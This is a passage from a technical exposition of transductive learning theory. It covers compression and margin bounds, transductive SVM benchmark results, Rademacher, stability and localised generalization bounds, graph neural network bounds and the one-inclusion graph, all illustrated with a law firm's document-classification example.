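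By Hoeffding's comparison of draws with and without replacement, $T$ is no larger here than for independent draws, so an inductive bound of this form carries over with its constant unchanged. One common choice of $\Delta$ is the relative entropy $\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$, for which $T$ is at most $2\sqrt{m}$ once $m \ge 8$. With five clusters and no training errors, the resulting bound allows 90 test errors, about half the Serfling figure but still well above the exact 59. Other choices use the fact that the population is finite. Derbeko and colleagues use a $\Delta$ for which $m\Delta$ is, up to a logarithmic correction, $m\,\mathrm{kl}(R_m\|R_n) + u\,\mathrm{kl}(R_u\|R_n)$. If the training error $R_m$ is below $R_n$, the test error $R_u$ must be above it by a matching amount, and the second term accounts for this.

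A firm may not want to draw a rule at random for each document. Catoni points out that the known inputs also help bound the error of a fixed rule, because we can count how often two rules disagree on them without any labels. If the random rule has an error of at most 8% and a fixed rule disagrees with it on 2% of the documents on average, the fixed rule's error is at most 10%.

### Compression

Some learners use only a few of their training points. Besides the smallest-rectangle learner, these include the support vector machine (SVM), whose boundary depends only on its *support vectors*, which for separable data are the points nearest the boundary. Derbeko and colleagues turn this into a weighting. Before the split, take every subset of $s$ inputs out of all $n$, and every way of labelling the subset, and run the learner on each. This produces at most $2^s\binom{n}{s}$ rules. No one has to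 carry out the computation; it is enough that the list doesn't depend on the split. Whichever training set comes up, if the learner's rule depends on only $s$ of its points, that rule is on the list. With equal weight for each size $s$ from 1 to $m$, the cost is

$$\ln m + s\ln 2 + \ln\binom{n}{s} .$$

For the law firm and a machine with five support vectors, this is 37.8. The formula then adds 48 percentage points to the training error, and even the exact count allows 318 test errors, or 35%, when the machine fits all the lawyer's labels. Each extra cluster adds only 0.7, while each of the five support vectors adds 6.6 on average, because the bound must account for which of the 1,000 documents it is as well as its label.

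The test inputs do not help much here. Derbeko and colleagues quote an inductive compression bound from Graepel and others that counts subsets of the 100 training points instead of subsets of all 1,000. With five support vectors and no training errors, this bound is 43%, a little better than the one that counts subsets of all 1,000. Weighting all subsets equally ignores information in the inputs, so Derbeko and colleagues suggest giving less weight to the many subsets that could not explain the data. Based on their bound, they also recommend looking for machines with fewer support vectors instead of wider margins.

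### The transductive support vector machine

Vapnik's own proposal was to weight labellings by margin. A linear separator labels a point by which side of the boundary $w\cdot x + b = 0$ it falls on. The *transductive support vector machine* (TSVM) chooses the test labels and the separator together, so that the margin is as wide as possible on all $n$ points:

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,y_{m+1},\dots,y_n} \tfrac12\|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } n \text{ points},$$

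where labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and the learner knows the first $m$ and may choose the rest. The distance from the boundary to the nearest point is at least $1/\|w\|$, so a small $\|w\|$ means a wide margin. In practice a softer version lets some points violate the margin for a penalty.

Vapnik proved that if all $n$ points lie in a ball of radius $R$, separators with margin at least $\rho$ can produce at most $(en/d)^d$ labellings, where $d = R^2/\rho^2 + 1$. This has the same form as Sauer's cap, but $d$ depends on the margin instead of the VC dimension, and the number of input features does not appear. A margin of a third of the radius gives $d = 10$ and the 423 errors in the table. A margin of half the radius gives $d = 5$, the natural log of the cap is 31.5, and the exact count allows 276 errors. To let the learner pick the margin afterwards, one can fix ten margin levels beforehand and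 give each a tenth of the weight, which adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the log term. Labellings with wide margins then share their level's weight with few others, so each gets more.

The margin must be taken over all $n$ points. An ordinary SVM's margin depends only on the training points, so it changes with the split and cannot define the weights here.

In text classification, the true labels should have a wide margin on the unlabelled documents because words that belong to one topic tend to occur together. Thorsten Joachims illustrates this with a small example in a chapter of the book that Chapelle and colleagues edited. Six documents use words such as *nuclear*, *physics*, *atom*, *parsley*, *basil* and *salt*. The first document has label A and the sixth has label B. Linear separators can give the other four documents any of the 16 possible combinations of labels. The first and third documents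 share no informative words, but the second overlaps with both, so the labelling with the widest margin puts the second and third with the first.

Finding the best labelling is hard because 900 test documents have $2^{900}$ possible labellings. Joachims describes exact methods that handle fewer than 100 test points in reasonable time. His own program starts from the labels that an ordinary SVM assigns and repeatedly swaps one positive and one negative test label whenever this improves the objective. It can handle up to 100,000 test points but may not find the best labelling. The bound still holds for the labelling it finds, because it covers every labelling on the list, but a poor search gives a narrower margin and a larger penalty in the bound.

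Swapping labels in pairs also keeps the number of positive test labels constant. The program needs this constraint because, in text classification, giving every test document the same label typically produces a wider margin than any other labelling. The program therefore takes the share of positives from the user or the training set. Joachims calls this a sign of a problem with the approach, and it shows that a wide margin is at best a rough guide to the correct labels.

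### How the method performed

Joachims published the best-known tests in 1999, using the Reuters-21578 collection of news stories. The standard division has 9,603 training and 3,299 test documents, and Joachims treated each of the ten most frequent topics as a separate yes-or-no problem. Each classifier marked exactly as many test documents as belonged to the topic, and its score was the percentage of the topic's test documents it found. With all 3,299 test documents, the TSVM's lead over the ordinary SVM was largest with 17 labels and shrank as the number of labels rose to 9,603. With 17 labels, the lead grew as the test set increased from 206 to 3,299 documents, though it began to level off towards the larger sizes.

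This division was the standard one for the collection, so the random-split guarantee does not strictly apply to its test set.

Later text experiments agreed in part. Joachims mentions a study of newsgroup articles in which the TSVM almost halved the error with 16 labels, but also one on protein functions in which it did significantly worse than the ordinary SVM. The benchmark chapter of the same 2006 book gives these test errors, in percent:

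| Data set | SVM, 10 labels | TSVM, 10 labels | SVM, 100 labels | TSVM, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g241c (artificial) | 47.3 | 24.7 | 23.1 | 18.5 |
| g241d (artificial) | 46.7 | 50.1 | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| Digit1 | 30.6 | 17.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| USPS digits | 20.0 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| COIL (object images) | 68.4 | 67.5 | 22.9 | 25.8 |
| BCI (brain signals) | 49.9 | 49.2 | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| Text | 45.4 | 31.2 | 26.5 | 24.5 |

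The TSVM did much better than the ordinary SVM on two or three data sets and worse on others. With ten labels it did worse even on g241d, which the editors count among the sets where no cluster contains both classes. A wide gap between clusters need not separate the classes. The editors were also disappointed by the Text results, and suspected that the cause was the task, which set one topic against all the others. When they separated just two topics with 100 labels, the ordinary SVM made 12% errors and the TSVM 2%.

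Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006) concluded from the evidence of that time that TSVMs can improve considerably on SVMs when labels are few and unlabelled points are many. Li and Zhou (2010), in *Improving Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines Through Unlabeled Instances Selection*, tested how often TSVMs do worse than SVMs, using 22 data sets and two kinds of separator, or 44 comparisons for each number of labels. The TSVM was significantly worse in 8 of the 44 with ten labels and in 19 with a hundred. On the USPS digits with ten labels and a linear separator, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 69.4%, while on a breast cancer data set it rose from 65.6% to 90.0%. Li and Zhou propose starting from the ordinary SVM's labels and accepting the TSVM's changes only for points that a clustering places clearly nearer to one class. This method does worse than the SVM much less often, but its gains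 are also smaller.

A transductive SVM (TSVM) can fail badly when the class proportions differ between the training and test data. In *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025), a TSVM scored 0.055 on a data set of letters and 0.25 on a data set of beans, while an ordinary SVM scored 0.911 and 0.94. A program that labels the test set in the same class proportions as the training set would be at a disadvantage in such a test, though that may not fully explain the results.

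### What the data must supply

The weights can come from clusters, margins or a random number generator, and the weighted bound still holds for every full sample, as long as the weights do not depend on the split and add up to at most 1. Because of that limit on their sum, at most 32 of the $2^{1000}$ possible labellings of the firm's documents can have a weight of $1/32$ or more. A weighting can therefore tighten the bound for some labellings only by leaving it loose for nearly all the others, so it would not help if the documents' labels were coin tosses.

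The test inputs can show that the documents fall into five groups, but we need knowledge of the subject to judge whether those groups line up with relevance. In another chapter of the 2006 book, Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum build this kind of assumption into the PAC model by adding a *compatibility* score, which measures how well a rule fits the unlabelled data, for instance whether it avoids cutting through dense regions. The benefit depends on whether the true rule scores high and most other rules score low on the data. If the data do not cluster at all, every rule is about equally compatible, and the assumption neither helps nor hurts.

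The benchmark results with ten labels depend almost entirely on assumptions of this kind. For a large test set, a single labelling fixed in advance that matches all ten training labels could still have a test error of 26% at 95% confidence. With two candidate labellings, the figure is 31%. No bound of this type could have guaranteed the TSVM's 17.8% error on Digit1 or ruled out its 50.1% error on g241d.

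## How tight are the bounds for large hypothesis classes?

Bounds that count labellings become weak when there are many labellings. For a class of VC dimension 10, the exact count gives a bound of 423 errors on the law firm's 900 test documents when there are no training errors. A neural network with millions of parameters can often produce every labelling of 1,000 documents, in which case counting gives no guarantee. Sharper bounds for large classes take into account how similar the rules are or which rules a learner is likely to pick.

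### Why the standard proofs fail

Inductive proofs for large classes usually rely on McDiarmid's inequality. It states that a quantity computed from independent draws stays close to its average if replacing any one draw changes it only a little. The proof replaces one draw while keeping the others fixed, which is impossible in a random split because replacing a training document means swapping it with a test document.

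Once a hypothesis's full-sample error is fixed, its training error determines its test error, so a proof cannot treat the two as independent measurements.

Hoeffding's comparison with independent draws avoids part of the problem, since it also applies to the largest gap over a whole class. But it bounds the gap between the training error and the full-sample error. Converting to the test error still multiplies this gap by $n/u$, so the bound is weak when the test set is small.

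### Fitting random signs

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each of the 1,000 documents, write down $+1$ or $-1$, and look for the rule whose labels agree with the most signs. A single fixed rule agrees with 500 on average. If no two documents mention *pension* equally often, the best threshold agrees with about 525. A class that contains every labelling agrees with all 1,000. For a set $F$ of functions and $m$ points $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the formal definition is

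$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(F) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\sup_{f \in F}\; \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \epsilon_i f(z_i)\right],$$

where the $\epsilon_i$ are the random signs. In an inductive bound, the gap between training error and future error is at most about this number plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{m}$.

Ran El-Yaniv and Dmitry Pechyony adapted the idea to random splits in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications*. Their version uses all $n$ points and a sign that can also be zero:

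$$\mathfrak R_{m+u}(F) = \left(\frac1m + \frac1u\right)\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\,\sup_{f \in F}\,\big(\sigma_1 f(z_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(z_n)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{with probability } mu/n^2\\ -1 & \text{with probability } mu/n^2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The zeros come from the ghost sample, which here is a second random split of the same points. The proof subtracts the test-minus-training gap under the second split from the gap under the first. A document that is in the training set in both splits, or in the test set in both, cancels out, while one that changes sides contributes with a plus or minus sign depending on the direction. With 100 training and 900 test documents, 82% of the signs are zero on average.

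Their bound applies to learners that give each point a score whose sign is the predicted label. Let $R_m^\gamma$ be a stricter training error that also penalises correct scores smaller than a chosen margin $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the class satisfies, up to a factor very close to 1 in the last term,

$$R_u \le R_m^\gamma + \frac{\mathfrak R_{m+u}(H)}{\gamma} + 5.05\left(\frac1m+\frac1u\right)\sqrt{\min(m,u)} + \sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1m+\frac1u\right)\ln\frac1\delta} .$$

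The third term arises because independent signs put a varying number of points on each side, whereas a real split always has exactly $m$ training points. For the law firm, this term is 56 percentage points, and the last term adds 13 more at 95% confidence. Together they add 69 points to the training error, even if the class contains a single rule.

### What the learner can compute

The score class $H$ does not involve labels, so the learner can compute its complexity from the inputs alone and, as with weights on labellings, may choose $H$ after seeing them. El-Yaniv and Pechyony write the vector of scores as $U\alpha$, where the matrix $U$ depends only on the inputs and the vector $\alpha$ may depend on the labels too. If $\alpha$ has length at most $\mu$, then

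$$\mathfrak R_{m+u}(H) \le \mu\sqrt{\frac{2}{mu}\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the singular values of $U$, which measure how strongly it stretches each direction.

For the firm's five clusters, $U$ can have one column per cluster, with a 1 for each member, and $\alpha$ can hold five scores between $-1$ and $1$. Then $\mu = \sqrt5$, the squared singular values add up to 1,000, and the bound on the complexity is 0.33. If instead $U$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ holds a free score for every document, the bound is 4.7, which is useless. El-Yaniv and Pechyony prove that such a trivial choice of $U$ always gives an error bound of at least 1.

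Even for the clusters, the full bound adds 102 points, while counting the 32 labellings adds 19. With 10,000 training and 10,000 test documents, the full bound adds 16 points and counting adds 2.5. The spectral formula is meant for methods with no short list of labellings, such as those that spread labels along the links of a network. In those network methods, $U$ may have a few large singular values and many small ones.

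A rule's error depends on the labels, but in binary classification with 0–1 loss, the Rademacher complexity of the errors does not, because multiplying a fair random sign by a label of ±1 gives another fair random sign. The complexity can therefore be computed without labels, but the resulting bound can be loose. Suppose all 100 of the lawyer's documents are relevant, and the hypothesis class contains only "everything is relevant" and "everything is irrelevant". Each rule has the same error on every subset, so the true gap is always zero, yet the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the errors on these documents is about 0.08.

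### Splitting the training set again

Tolstikhin, Zhivotovskiy and Blanchard (2015), in *Permutational Rademacher Complexity*, replace the signs with random splits of only the $m$ labelled points. They divide these points into two halves and find the rule with the largest gap between its average errors on the halves. The average of that gap over all such divisions is the *permutational Rademacher complexity*, $\hat Q$. In the example, it is 0 when all the labels are the same and about 0.08 when half of the 100 documents are relevant.

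When $m = u$ and $m$ is even, it controls the average largest gap from both sides:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\hat Q] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h \in H}\,(R_u - R_m)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\hat Q] .$$

This lower bound has no extra terms, so a class with a small average gap must also have a small $\hat Q$. No such lower bound is known for the version with three-valued signs. The published proofs cover only training and test sets of equal size.

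The learner can compute $\hat Q$ from the training labels, and the resulting bound is

$$R_u \le R_m + \hat Q + 2\sqrt{\frac{2n\ln(2/\delta)}{(n-1/2)^2}} .$$

With 500 training and 500 test documents, the last term is 17 points at 95% confidence, while the corresponding terms in El-Yaniv and Pechyony's bound add up to 53 points. Computing $\hat Q$ requires searching the class for the worst rule on each division, which is feasible for thresholds but not for a large neural network.

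### Learners that barely change

The stability approach ignores the rest of the class and looks only at what one algorithm does. Call an algorithm *$\beta$-stable* if exchanging one training point with one test point, and training again, changes the loss on every point by at most $\beta$. For squared losses of at most $B^2$, the results of Cortes and colleagues combine to show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm's rule satisfies

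$$R_u \le R_m + \beta + \left(2\beta + B^2\Big(\frac1m+\frac1u\Big)\right)\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{mu}{m+u} .$$

The first $\beta$ bounds the average gap between test and training loss. After the exchange, the old training point is a test point, so by symmetry the average gap equals the average change in loss on one point, which is at most $\beta$. The bracket is the most that one exchange can change the gap, and applying their concentration inequality for random splits to it gives the final term.

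Suppose the letter-dating program's errors are scaled so that $B = 1$. With 100 training and 900 test letters, the bound adds $0.129 + 24.2\beta$ at 95% confidence. This amount is 0.15 if one exchange changes no loss by more than 0.001, and 0.37 if the limit is 0.01. The bound is useful only when $\beta$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt{\min(m,u)}$. Cortes and colleagues show that several widely used transductive regression methods can fail to meet this condition, and that adding a constraint to some of them makes them more stable. In their experiments, the bound also helped to choose the radius of the neighbourhood that one algorithm uses around each point.

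### Looking only at good rules

The Rademacher bounds shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt{\min(m,u)}$, partly because they allow for the worst rule in the class, even though ERM does not pick it. *Localisation* measures complexity only among rules whose error is close to the best.

Let $\psi(r)$ bound the average largest gap among rules with excess error at most $r$. If the learner's excess error is at most $r$, then it is also at most about $\psi(r)$, so we can discard the rules with larger excess error and repeat. Suppose $\psi(r) = \sqrt{0.01\,r}$. Starting from $r = 1$, the bounds are 0.1, 0.032, 0.018 and 0.013, and they approach 0.01, where $\psi(r) = r$. This *fixed point* is a tenth of the first bound, which uses the complexity of the whole class.

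The argument works only if rules with nearly the best error behave like the best rule on most points. Two rules could have the same 30% error but disagree on 60% of the documents, because they are wrong on different ones. The usual assumption excludes this by requiring the average squared difference in loss from the best rule to be at most a constant times the excess error. It always holds for 0–1 loss in the realizable case and for squared loss over a convex class.

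*Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning* (Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft, 2014) gave the first localised bounds for random splits. The table shows later improvements by Yingzhen Yang. The failure probability is a small multiple of $e^{-x}$. The fixed points $r_m$ and $r_u$ are for samples of size $m$ and $u$, $r_{u,m}$ covers differences between any two rules, and $r^*$ covers differences from the rule that is best on the full sample.

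| Bound | Split sizes | Excess error, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Tolstikhin and colleagues | Any | $\frac{n}{u}\left(r_m + \frac{x}{m}\right) + \frac{n}{m}\left(r_u + \frac{x}{u}\right)$ |
| Yang's 2025 conference paper | $u \gg m^2$ or $m \gg u^2$ | $r_{u,m} + r^* + \frac{x}{\min(u,m)}$ |
| Yang, extending that paper | Any | $r_{u,m} + r^* + \frac{x\,\log_2(4\min(u,m)/\delta)}{\min(u,m)}$ |
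| Yang, September 2026 | Any | $r_{u,m} + r^* + \frac{x}{\min(u,m)}$ |

A larger test set can make the 2014 bound worse because of the two factors that multiply its fixed points. With 100 labels and a million test documents, $n/m$ is about 10,000. If $r_u$ is 0.001, which is typical of a class whose fixed point shrinks like $1/\sqrt u$, the bound on the excess error is above 10.

*Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (Yang, 2023, since extended) removes those factors for every split size, but its bound has a second failure probability $\delta$ and a logarithm in the confidence term. If the smaller set in the split has 100 points and $\delta = 0.01$, the logarithm multiplies that term by about 15. Yang's *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (September 2026) removes the logarithm as well. When the test set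 is at least as large as the training set, its bound has the same form as the classical inductive one, a fixed point plus $x/m$.

### The swap walk

The 2026 proof works with exchanges between the two sets from the start, so it does not need independent draws.

1. *Define the walk.* Take the smaller of the two sets, and at each step exchange a random member with a random point outside it. The sizes never change, and a uniformly random split stays uniformly random.
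2. *Measure one swap.* Let $g$ be the largest gap between test and training averages over the class. The average squared increase in $g$ from a swap depends on how large the functions' squared values are on the full sample, and on a second quantity $Q$. This is the most by which any function's average square on the smaller set exceeds its average square on the full sample.
3. *Go from one swap to all splits.* A theorem about this walk, its *modified log-Sobolev inequality*, shows that a quantity that changes little in a typical swap can't vary much over all splits. The proof applies it to $g$ and $Q$ together, because $Q$ also varies with the split.
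4. *Bound the tail.* The result is a differential inequality for the average of $e^{\lambda g + \theta Q}$. Solving it shows that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-x}$, $g$ exceeds its average by at most a constant times $\sqrt{rx/\min(u,m)} + \mathbb{E}[Q] + x/\min(u,m)$, where $r$ bounds the functions' average squares.
5. *Localise.* Slice the class by excess error and rescale the slices so that they all have the same spread. The inequality then applies once to the combined class, so the slicing adds nothing to the failure probability.
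6. *Compare two rules.* Two applications show that the ERM rule and the best rule for the test set are both nearly optimal on the full sample. A third bounds the difference between their test errors, which gives a total failure probability of $3e^{-x}$.

### Two consequences

In the realizable case with $u \ge m \ge d$, any ERM rule has a test error of at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\,\ln(me/d)}{m} + \frac{x}{m} .$$

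An older bound by Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz had $\ln(ne/d)$ in place of $\ln(me/d)$, so it grew with the test set. With 1,000 labels and $d = 10$, the older logarithm rises from 6.3 for 1,000 test points to 12.5 for a million, while the new logarithm stays at 5.6. Yang's earlier paper had already replaced $n$ with $m$, and the 2026 paper improves the confidence term. Because of the remaining logarithm, this bound for ERM does not match the best possible rate, $d/m$, which a randomised learner attains.

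The other consequence concerns *kernel* methods, which predict from a measure of similarity between inputs. The learner can write down the similarity of every pair among the $n$ inputs, divide by $n$, and compute the eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_1 \ge \hat\lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of this matrix. They fall quickly if a few patterns explain most of the variation among the inputs. Under conditions on the loss similar to those above, the excess error is at most a constant times

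$$\min_{Q}\left[\,Q\Big(\frac1u+\frac1m\Big) + \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{q>Q}\hat\lambda_q}{u}} + \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{q>Q}\hat\lambda_q}{m}}\;\right] + \frac{x}{\min(u,m)},$$

where $Q$ is now the number of patterns that the bound treats as free parameters. Suppose $\hat\lambda_q = 2^{-q}$ and both sets have 10,000 points. Treating no pattern separately gives 0.02 for the expression in brackets, and treating ten separately gives 0.0026. The learner does not have to choose $Q$, because the bound holds for the best value.

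### Rates and numbers

These results describe how errors shrink as the sets grow, and their constants can be large. In the 2026 bound for general classes, the factor in front of $x/\min(u,m)$ is at least about 1,800 for losses between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, that term alone exceeds 100% unless both sets have more than 7,300 points. The next table shows how many percentage points each bound adds at 95% confidence, before any term for class complexity or algorithm instability. The last row bounds the excess error, and the others bound the gap between test and training error.

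| Bound | 100 training, 900 test | 10,000 training, 10,000 test |
|---|---|---|
| Three-valued signs (El-Yaniv and Pechyony) | 69 | 11.8 |
| Permutational complexity, from training labels | Not proved for unequal sets | 3.8 |
| Stability, with $\beta = 0$ | 12.9 | 1.7 |
| Yang, September 2026 | Over 100 | At least 74 |

Of the four bounds, the newest has the best rate but is the least useful at these sizes. For a short list of labellings, the exact count is still better than all four.

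### Information about the split

Tang and Liu measure how much the learned rule $W$ reveals about the split $Z$. For losses between 0 and 1, and again up to a factor close to 1,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_u - R_m]\,\big| \le \sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1m+\frac1u\right) I(W;Z)},$$

where $I(W;Z)$ is their mutual information in nats. A learner that picks one of 1,001 thresholds reveals at most $\ln 1{,}001 \approx 6.9$ nats, so the law firm's average gap is at most 20 points. A learner that memorises which documents the lawyer labelled reveals up to 322 nats, and the bound is 134 points.

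This bound holds on average over splits. The version that holds for a single split with probability $1-\delta$ contains $I(W;Z)/\delta$, which at 95% confidence is 20 times the information. Even a rule that reveals only 1 nat then has a bound of 73 points.

For a large network, nobody can calculate $I(W;Z)$ directly. Tang and Liu bound it for two common training algorithms, AdaGrad and Adam, using the size of the gradients during training. Their numerical tests use the version with pairs and replace the network's parameters with the network's predictions on each pair, the pair's two losses, or the difference between those losses.

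### Tests on graphs

A *graph neural network* labels the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Each layer replaces a node's features with a weighted average of that node's and its neighbours' features, then transforms the result. All the nodes and links are known from the start, and a random subset of the nodes gets labels, so the task fits the random-split setting. The averaging makes the nodes' features depend on one another, so proofs that assume independent inputs don't apply.

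Tang and Liu trained two kinds of network: GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GPR-GNN, which learns how much weight to give each round of averaging. They used artificial graphs and four real ones, Cora, CiteSeer, Actor and Chameleon. They also classified images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bounds on the average gap were below the trivial value. They came closer to the measured gap as the number of labels grew, and moved away from it as the ratio of test points to training points grew, because the information became harder to estimate. On the artificial graphs the three variants almost coincided, possibly because the gap itself was small.

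Estimating these bounds involves retraining the network on many other splits, which requires labels for points that would normally be in the test set. The bounds can therefore explain results on a benchmark with known labels, but a firm that has labelled only 100 documents can't compute them.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport*, instead use the features that the network computes. For each class, they measure the *Wasserstein distance* between the features of its training nodes and those of its test nodes, meaning the least average distance the points must move to turn one set into the other. The main term of their bound is the sum over classes of this distance, averaged over random splits and multiplied by the steepest rate at which the classifier's margin for that class changes. The sum is divided by the required margin $\gamma$,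 so the term is smaller when the classes are far apart. The bound also has terms for unequal class proportions in the two sets and for the confidence level.

They tested it on nine graphs, five in which neighbours usually share a class and four in which they usually do not. For each of five kinds of network, they trained 18 configurations, with 1 to 32 layers and three sizes of final classifier, and ranked them by bound and by measured gap. They compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and $-1$ when they are opposite.

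| Bound | Combinations of graph and network tested | Positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, estimated from training labels | 45 | 44 |
| PAC-Bayesian (Bégin and colleagues) | 45 | 12 |
| Rademacher, adapted to graph networks | 18 | 5 |

The Wasserstein bound's correlation was above 0.7 in 31 of the 45 combinations. The other two bounds usually ranked the configurations in the wrong order. Park and colleagues could not include a stability bound made for graph networks, because it grows exponentially with the number of layers and the computation overflowed.

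The distances may also explain why the gap does not always grow with depth. Each round of averaging helps by pulling nodes of the same class together, but it also pulls different classes together, which hurts. When Park and colleagues added layers on Cora and CiteSeer, the measured gap first rose and then fell.

Rank correlation tests only the trend, so these results do not show that the Wasserstein bound is tight. A bound could rank every configuration correctly and still be above 100% for all of them. The version computed from training labels is also an estimate, since the theorem uses the classes of the test nodes. So far, the bound's practical value is in training. When Park and colleagues added a smooth version of the distance term to the training objective, accuracy improved in 32 of 36 combinations of graph and network. The largest gain was from 56.1% to 64.7%, on the Roman-empire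 graph, where only about 5% of links join nodes of the same class.

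## What is the best a learner can do when one label is hidden?

For large hypothesis classes, the bounds so far have large constants or contain a logarithm that the best possible rate does not have. With a single test point, theorists can do much better by representing every strategy the learner could use as a choice of direction for each edge of a graph. They can then use the graph to find the smallest error that any strategy can guarantee.

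In the hidden-label game, an adversary labels $n$ inputs, one label is hidden at random, and the learner guesses it from all the inputs and the other $n-1$ labels. The learner's error is the probability that it guesses wrong against the adversary's most damaging choice. In the realizable version, the adversary's labels must come from a rule in the class.

### Boxes

The earlier example with rectangles extends to any number of dimensions. Suppose the law firm describes each document by $k$ word counts (here $k$ is the number of features, not errors), and a document is relevant if each count lies in a certain range for that word. The relevant documents are those in an axis-aligned box in $k$ dimensions, and the class of such boxes has VC dimension $2k$.

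As with rectangles, ERM can be wrong every time. If the adversary chooses $n$ different points that are all irrelevant, a tiny box around the hidden point always agrees with the visible labels, and ERM may always pick that box.

Picking the smallest box around the visible relevant points works far better. A box has $2k$ faces, and one relevant point on each face is enough to determine it, so the error is at most $2k/n$. For ten word counts and 1,000 documents, this bound is 2%.

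This argument needs a smallest consistent rule, which many classes lack. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a construction that works for every class.

### The one-inclusion graph

Before it sees any labels, the learner can list every labelling that the class produces on the $n$ inputs. In the *one-inclusion graph*, each of these labellings is a vertex, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one point. If the hidden label is at that point, the visible labels fit both labellings, and the learner can't be sure which is correct. If only one labelling fits the visible labels, the learner knows the hidden label.

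A deterministic learner must therefore choose one end of each edge, which we can draw as an arrow pointing to that end. If the true labelling is $y$, the learner errs when the hidden point's arrow leads away from $y$. The number of arrows leading away from a vertex is its *out-degree*, so the learner's worst-case error is the largest out-degree in the graph divided by $n$.

Take three documents that mention *pension* 1, 4 and 7 times. In that order, thresholds can label them 000, 001, 011 or 111, where 1 means relevant. The graph is a path:

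$$000 \;-\; 001 \;-\; 011 \;-\; 111$$

One possible strategy is to answer "relevant" whenever there is doubt, which makes all three arrows point to the right.

| Visible labels | Labellings that fit | Guess | Wrong if the truth is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 ? | 000 and 001 | 1 | 000 |
| 0 ? 1 | 001 and 011 | 1 | 001 |
| ? 1 1 | 011 and 111 | 1 | 011 |

No vertex has more than one outgoing arrow, so the error is 1/3. A deterministic learner can't do better, because every arrow has to leave some vertex. If both arrows at 001 pointed away from it, the error would be 2/3.

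Both ends of every edge come from rules that fit the visible labels, so every choice of arrows is a version of ERM. The example with boxes shows how much the choice matters. There, the all-irrelevant labelling has $n$ neighbours, each with one relevant point. The unlucky learner points all $n$ arrows away from the all-irrelevant labelling, while the smallest-box learner points them all towards it, so only one of the $n$ arrows leaves each neighbour.

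Randomizing lowers the error a little further. On the path, suppose the learner chooses 001 over 000 with probability 3/4, chooses 011 over 111 with probability 3/4, and chooses between 001 and 011 with equal probability. Each of the four labellings then has an expected out-degree of 3/4, so the error is 1/4. Each edge contributes one unit of out-degree, split between its two ends, and here three units are spread evenly over four vertices. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* states the general result, which goes back to Alon and Tarsi. The smallest achievable maximum expected out-degree equals the largest number of edges per vertex in any subgraph.

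### Why the error is at most $d/n$

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that, for a class of VC dimension $d$, the edges of the one-inclusion graph can always be directed so that every vertex has out-degree at most $d$, which bounds the learner's error by $d/n$.

**Counting edges.** Any set $F$ of labellings with VC dimension at most $d$ has at most $d$ edges per vertex. *Polynomial-in-r bounds for forbidden traces of uniform hypergraphs* (2026) gives a short proof by induction on the number of points. Remove one point $x$. Let $F_\cup$ be the set of labellings of the other points that occur in $F$ with at least one label for $x$, and $F_\cap$ the set of those that occur with both. Then $|F| = |F_\cup| + |F_\cap|$. There are $|F_\cap|$ edges between labellings that differ at $x$. Every other edge of $F$ corresponds to an edge of $F_\cup$, and if it occurs with both labels for $x$, its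 second copy corresponds to an edge of $F_\cap$. The set $F_\cup$ has VC dimension at most $d$. The set $F_\cap$ has VC dimension at most $d-1$, because if it produced all labellings of some $d$ points, $F$ would produce all labellings of those points together with $x$. By induction, the number of edges of $F$ is at most

$$d\,|F_\cup| + (d-1)\,|F_\cap| + |F_\cap| = d\,|F| .$$

**Balancing arrows.** We start with any choice of directions. If some vertex $v$ has out-degree above $d$, let $W$ be the set of vertices reachable from $v$ by following arrows, including $v$. No arrow leaves $W$, so the out-degrees in $W$ add up to the number of edges inside $W$, which is at most $d|W|$. Since $v$ has out-degree above $d$, some vertex $w$ in $W$ must have out-degree below $d$. Reversing every arrow on a path from $v$ to $w$ lowers the out-degree of $v$ by one, raises that of $w$ by one, and leaves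 the others unchanged. Repeating this step eventually brings every out-degree down to $d$ or less.

The bound is tight to within a factor of about two when $d$ is large. If the class can label some $d$ points in every possible way, the adversary can choose those points and fill the remaining $n-d$ places with copies of one of them. It then tosses a fair coin for the label of each of the other $d-1$ points. When the draw hides one of these labels, the learner can only guess, so its error is at least $(d-1)/(2n)$.

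The $d/n$ bound is an average over the hidden position, so it does not by itself guarantee low error with 95% confidence. In the realizable case, however, learners that achieve it can be converted into PAC learners with little loss.

### More than two labels

Suppose the firm sorts its documents by subject instead of relevance. If one label is hidden, several subjects may fit the visible labels. The labellings that agree on all the visible labels form a *hyperedge*, an edge that can join more than two vertices. The learner picks one labelling in the hyperedge and is wrong if any other is correct, so a hyperedge of $s$ labellings contributes $s-1$ errors.

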